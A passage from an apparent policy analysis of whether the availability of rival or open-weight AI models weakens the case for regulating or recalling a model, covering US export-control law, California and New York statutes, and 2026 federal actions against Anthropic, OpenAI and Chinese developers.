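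It is arguable whether the procedure applied to the order. The procedure covers products that the government controls for national security reasons, and Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were based on such concerns. But Lutnick's letter cited laws on technology that foreign military intelligence could use. The definition of comparable quality also refers to the Commerce Control List, the department's list of controlled products. The government could therefore argue that the procedure is meant for products on that list, not for an order to one company. The order ended after 18 days, long before the department would have had to decide.

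The procedure also implements an old statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, and its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia and Romania, which are now NATO allies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the 1979 act but kept existing regulations in force until the department changes them. The 2018 act refers to availability in a codified statement of policy that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. An exporter can cite this passage, but it does not entitle anyone to a licence or an investigation.

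The 2018 act also exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary judicial review that the environmental groups used against BLM. Anthropic could not simply have argued, as the groups did, that the government acted irrationally by ignoring the evidence on substitutes. It would probably have had to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

In 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's control, he exempted them from mandatory reviews of foreign availability. According to his order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, letting the public or the courts examine the facts about foreign encryption would expose classified information. He also determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. A government that relied on secret tests of rival AI models could use the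 same reasoning.

### Publicly accessible information in AI statutes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These incidents include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

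The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The act defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on a broad range of data, so the term covers Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.3 as well as Claude. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk because a rival's model gives the same answer, though it can if a textbook contains the same information.

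The clause thus sets the baseline at sources other than AI, which mostly keeps new models from shifting it. A gap remains because people publish model outputs. If somebody uses an open-weight model to write a dangerous protocol and posts it on a website, a developer could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also applies only to information, so a developer cannot use it to exclude the risk that its model will carry out a cyberattack by itself, even if many other models could do the same.

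An earlier California bill, SB 1047, vetoed by the governor in 2024, had a looser clause. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a "covered model", meaning a model above set thresholds of computing power and cost. A rival model below those thresholds would have counted as an alternative source.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with causation and had no exclusion for public information. If a person used a model to cause a disaster, the harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's actions were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented the harm. A developer might have argued that its model was not a substantial factor because the attacker could have used another one. But each of the two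 gunmen in Parfit's example could make the same argument about the other, and courts have long used the substantial-factor test to keep both from escaping liability. New York later brought the act closer to SB 53, so this wording shows how a legislature can draft such a rule but does not describe the law that takes effect in January 2027.

Neither state's law creates a recall power like the one Lutnick used. Under SB 53, availability affects what a developer must assess and disclose, but not whether it may release a model.

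### Proving substitution for a model

The courts and the export regulation require someone to prove substitution as a fact. For an AI model, that person would have to name the rival and the harmful task, give each model's success rate and the date on which misusers could get the rival, and estimate how many of them could run it. Anthropic named the rivals and the task in its replication test but did not give success rates or address what misusers with different skills and budgets would do.

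The economic reasoning in the Wyoming case does not carry over well to open-weight models. Coal gets more expensive as mines dig more of it, so rivals rarely replace all the coal a blocked mine would have produced. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Running the model still costs money, but an open-weight model can replace a blocked one much more fully than other mines can replace lost coal. A developer who can point to an equivalent open-weight model therefore has a better case than a mining company.

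Until an equivalent model exists, the regulator has the better case. A coal mine that opens four months late does almost as much damage, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but defenders can use a four-month delay in a model's release to fix software flaws. A rival AI developer may also train on the outputs of the model the regulator is considering blocking, whereas a coal mine in Indonesia does not need the Australian mine to open first.

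Similar coal releases similar amounts of carbon dioxide per tonne wherever it comes from, but two equally capable AI models can differ greatly in their safeguards and in how often they cause harm without being asked to. A developer would therefore have to prove more than equal capability to show that the risk is the same.

The burden of proof may also fall on a different party. The mining companies needed permission to dig, so Holgate could reasonably expect them to support their claims. An American AI developer generally needs no licence to release a model at home. Officials who order a recall are changing the situation, and the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick accordingly asked the department, not Anthropic, for its comparison of other models.

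## Whether the argument has stopped regulators from acting

A court can make a mining company prove that other mines would replace its coal. An official who decides not to regulate AI rarely has to prove anything, and may give a public reason that had little to do with the decision. Three questions help to judge how much the availability argument mattered in a particular case:

1. Did officials cite available substitutes or foreign rivals?
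2. Did they act anyway?
3. What else could explain the outcome?

The argument is most likely to have stopped an official who was ready to act, heard it, cited it and then held back. If an official acted after hearing it, the argument did not prevent action, but it may have made the action shorter or milder. It also matters which version of the argument the official used.

### The Commerce Department's report on open weights

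In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models "at this time". It counted only marginal risks, measured against a baseline that included closed models. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to settle whether the government should restrict open-weight models.

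*Policy Approaches*, a chapter of NTIA's report, compared three policies: restricting access to the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It made the availability argument in one sentence, saying that if other countries that can build such models do not restrict them, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". NTIA listed this among many drawbacks of restriction, which could also slow safety research, drive investment and talent abroad, and face legal challenges on free-speech grounds. In favor of restriction, it said that withholding weights could keep rival countries from building on American models.

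NTIA therefore cited substitutes and recommended restraint, but the lack of evidence explains its recommendation better. The availability argument had more influence through its effect on the standard of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found that year that most studies of misuse offer no evidence of a marginal risk. If the government restricts models only when someone has shown such a risk, developers can keep publishing weights by default.

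The agency wanted to keep the option of restricting some models later. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the Benton Institute's summary of the report, the agency recommended tracking the lag between leading closed models and open ones, developing benchmarks, and restricting access if the evidence called for it. The government could use the lag to prepare.

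On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now measures the lag.

### Newsom's veto

On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

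This resembles the availability argument, since a rule for large models achieves little if small ones can do the same damage. But Newsom objected that the bill covered too few models, which a broader rule would have fixed. He did not mention China or any other foreign competitor. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, so he evidently did not think it futile to regulate alone.

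He said he also vetoed the bill because it did not consider whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, and because it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he worried about innovation in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. If the danger from small models had decided the 2024 veto, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. The newer law mainly requires disclosure, so the burden that SB 1047 placed on developers probably mattered more to him than the models it left out.

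### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026, a developer's disclosure prompted some US officials to consider stronger rules, which they then dropped. That makes this the best candidate for a case where the argument weakened the will to act.

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. The administration also seemed to be considering requiring companies to share their models with the government before release. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

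The president planned to sign a milder order on 21 May with chief executives present, but the White House withdrew it at the last minute because he and senior advisers had concerns and technology executives opposed it. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under a leaked draft, developers would have voluntarily given the government access to their models for 90 days before releasing them to others. The final order shortened this to at most 30 days and kept participation voluntary.

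Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests of cyber capabilities, which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government early access and work with it to choose the first trusted users. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

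The order does not mention China or the availability of substitutes. It credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". CSIS thinks the cut from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others who, like the industry, feared that regulation would harm innovation and threaten the American edge over China. If so, rivalry with China was one reason for the weaker order. Other reasons were the executives' access to the president and the administration's general dislike of regulation, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

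Nothing in the commentary suggests that officials thought blocking Mythos would be futile. OpenAI had already given a select group of users access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which CSIS describes as having similar capabilities. Meanwhile, federal agencies were scrambling to get access to Mythos.

The order also left the government with more power than section 3(c) alone implies, because that clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later Lutnick used one of those powers against Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance. Developers may not feel free to decline after seeing the government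 shut down a competitor's model.

### Restrictions despite substitutes

Officials kept the Fable 5 order in place after hearing Anthropic's availability argument. On the day Lutnick lifted it, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). He, at least, did not consider such models too common to be worth controlling.

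By then the government had also restricted a model from Anthropic's main competitor. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* states that the government requested this limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick then phoned the company to warn it not to proceed until more agencies had agreed.

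Neither the government nor OpenAI is reported to have raised the question of substitutes. OpenAI complained that such a process would keep its tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and international partners. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked "the government picking the customers" (quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the best route to a wider release within weeks, and The Next Web (2026) quotes its view that the process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI could also see what had happened to Anthropic when it refused a request two weeks earlier.

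The availability argument would have given officials a reason to leave both companies alone, but they restricted the newest models of both. For a few days, customers could not replace one with the other, though GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight models remained available. The officials have not explained whether they restricted GPT-5.6 to remove a substitute or because they were worried about the model itself.

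Much earlier, in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after finding the company's answers about how it handled the data unsatisfactory. DeepSeek's app also disappeared from the Italian app stores, though anyone could still download the weights of its R1 model.

The availability of substitutes did not affect the Italian case because the authority was concerned with what DeepSeek did with its users' data. Users who switched to another chatbot, or ran R1 on their own computers, stopped sending data to DeepSeek. A high substitution rate therefore made the block less disruptive without making it less effective. The same authority had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, also on data-protection grounds, so it was not singling out a Chinese company.

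### Washington's response to Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave American officials a chance to use the availability argument themselves. The Chinese model was cheap, came close to the American ones, and had weights that anyone could download, which made it a better substitute than any Anthropic had cited in June.

Most officials responded by trying to restrict Moonshot. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of distilling American models and suggested it had evaded controls on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan reports in *White House* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was investigating how Chinese companies had obtained their chips, and that the government was reportedly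 considering curbs on foreign open models. Thorbecke, in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence.

In 2025, before Kimi K3, officials considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to The Week's *AI*.

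American start-ups then used the availability argument to defend the Chinese models. On 22 July, 179 of them wrote to the administration that losing access to models available abroad would act as "a tax on intelligence". The Week reports that a coalition of about 200 companies claimed restricting the models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American firms. The start-ups had a stronger case on this point than Anthropic had in June, because an American ban could not withdraw weights that Moonshot had already published, and foreign attackers would ignore it. The start-ups also benefit from cheap models, as Anthropic benefited from selling Fable 5.

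David Sacks came closest to treating Kimi K3 as a reason to control American models less. He wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the United States would keep winning if it did not "sabotage ourselves with unnecessary rules". Sacks no longer ran AI policy at the White House, though he still had influence with the president. He had already favoured light regulation before Kimi K3 existed.

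Bessent instead told Congress on 15 September that American open models were the key to countering China, Revell reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* adds that he still wanted to deny other countries advanced chips. A strong American open model would give companies an alternative to Kimi K3. But no government could recall it either, and it would join the baseline for every later release, so Bessent's policy could strengthen the availability argument.

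The government kept to its own plans after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In early August it introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models, according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*, though the scope and requirements were unclear. Officials seem to have used the Kimi K3 release mainly as a reason to act against China.

### September statements about China

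Dario Amodei's call on 12 September for the industry to slow down forced American politicians to respond to a developer asking for restraint. Trump said the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate, as Murphy reports in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Bessent had already said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

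All three men argued that a worse actor would lead, not that substitutes make restrictions pointless. Johnson opposes an international regulator and a moratorium on development but supports independent auditors and transparency, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

None of them distinguished between slowing development and holding back finished models, though holding models back need not shrink the American lead. Their warnings about China are therefore stronger arguments against a moratorium on development than against an order like the one in June.

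Johnson and Sacks's reply to Amodei also conflicts with the claim that acting alone is futile. In February, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone because competitors would carry on, and by September the companies were citing their competitors as a reason for common rules. Basu reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) that Johnson and Sacks, two leading opponents of those rules, told the laboratories to slow themselves down without involving Washington. Either they did not accept that acting alone was pointless or they did not expect the companies to do it.

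Their resistance has other explanations. The administration had followed what Basu calls a doctrine of "build faster, regulate less, beat China" since January 2025, long before Anthropic announced Mythos. Sacks and other Trump allies suspected the leading companies of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Johnson said he did not want Congress to rush into rules it did not yet understand.

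Bessent shared the suspicion about the companies. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told a House committee the best guarantee of safety is to make developers liable for what they build. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety with each other, and Bessent urged Congress not to exempt them. He thus supported restraint through liability but opposed the waiver, in the same week that he stressed the danger from China.

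Amodei's warning did persuade some of Trump's allies. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said it had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up.

Chinese commentators suspected the Americans of the same motives. Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies wanted others to slow down "while they keep running". If officials in both countries believe this of each other, each government has a reason not to move first.

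The two countries still held talks. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two sides alert each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The United States left chip controls, the most contentious issue, out of the proposal, which did not require either side to give up any capability.

### The accord, the bills and the next Congress

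Later in September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mainly about internal and external auditors, though it left room for later regulation. The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so a company that honours it has less reason to fear that a domestic competitor will gain by skipping the audits. But the government cannot enforce it, and it does not bind Chinese developers.

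Two bills would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced one on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House version the next day. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard summarises the House bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:

- It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.
- It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and let the department's head adjust the figure every year.
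- Until the new department had a full staff and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet released.
- It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison.

A pause for every developer answers the objection that an American rival would supply the same model, but not the objection that a Chinese rival would. The pause also has no fixed end, which makes this problem worse, because staffing a new federal department could easily take longer than the nine-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates. Chinese developers would probably slow down too, but nobody knows by how much. Those who cite China therefore have a stronger case against these bills than against any of the restrictions the government imposed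 in June.

Both bills were still in committee when The Standard reported on them. Their supporters will have a better chance in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". AP reports that there is no consensus on what a final law should contain, and Trump could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

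The milder proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that lets a developer stop its systems. Incident reports are useful to a government even if every rival has the same capability, but a kill switch works only on systems the developer runs, so it could not stop a downloaded Chinese model that a customer had switched to.

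Public opinion may weigh against arguments about China. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing ways to slow its development.

### Records that would show its weight

Officials have used these arguments more often against general rules than against sudden orders. Rivalry with China probably helped weaken the plans for the June executive order, and politicians cited it against a moratorium in September, but neither that rivalry nor available substitutes stopped Lutnick from acting against Fable 5. This may be because a general rule takes months of drafts and hearings, which gives opponents time to make their case, while a few officials can issue an order within a day. An order that lasts for weeks also threatens a national lead less than a permanent rule does.

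But the pattern could also come from what the public gets to see. Orders that officials issued are public, while orders that they considered and dropped because other models could do the same usually leave no public trace. The argument may have stopped several of them. The records that would help to find out include:

- The Commerce Department's answer to the four House members who asked in June whether it had tested other models against the same standard as Fable 5.
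- The drafts of Executive Order 14409, with the comments of agencies and companies on the licensing idea and on the cut from 90 days to 30.
- Messages between OpenAI and the White House about GPT-5.6, especially any that compare it with other models.
- Files on models that officials examined and left alone, such as GPT-5.5. If these cite Chinese equivalents as the reason, the argument has had more effect than the public cases suggest.

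Comparing dates would also help. Officials who believed that substitutes made restrictions pointless should have lost interest in restricting a capability soon after a rival released it, whereas a rival's release should have made little difference to officials who acted for other reasons.

Congressional committees can subpoena such records, and the majority party controls the committees. Democrats could therefore ask for them from January. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a special AI committee with subpoena power. The NSA's test results would show how officials rank American models, but they are classified, so the committees may be able to read them but not publish them.
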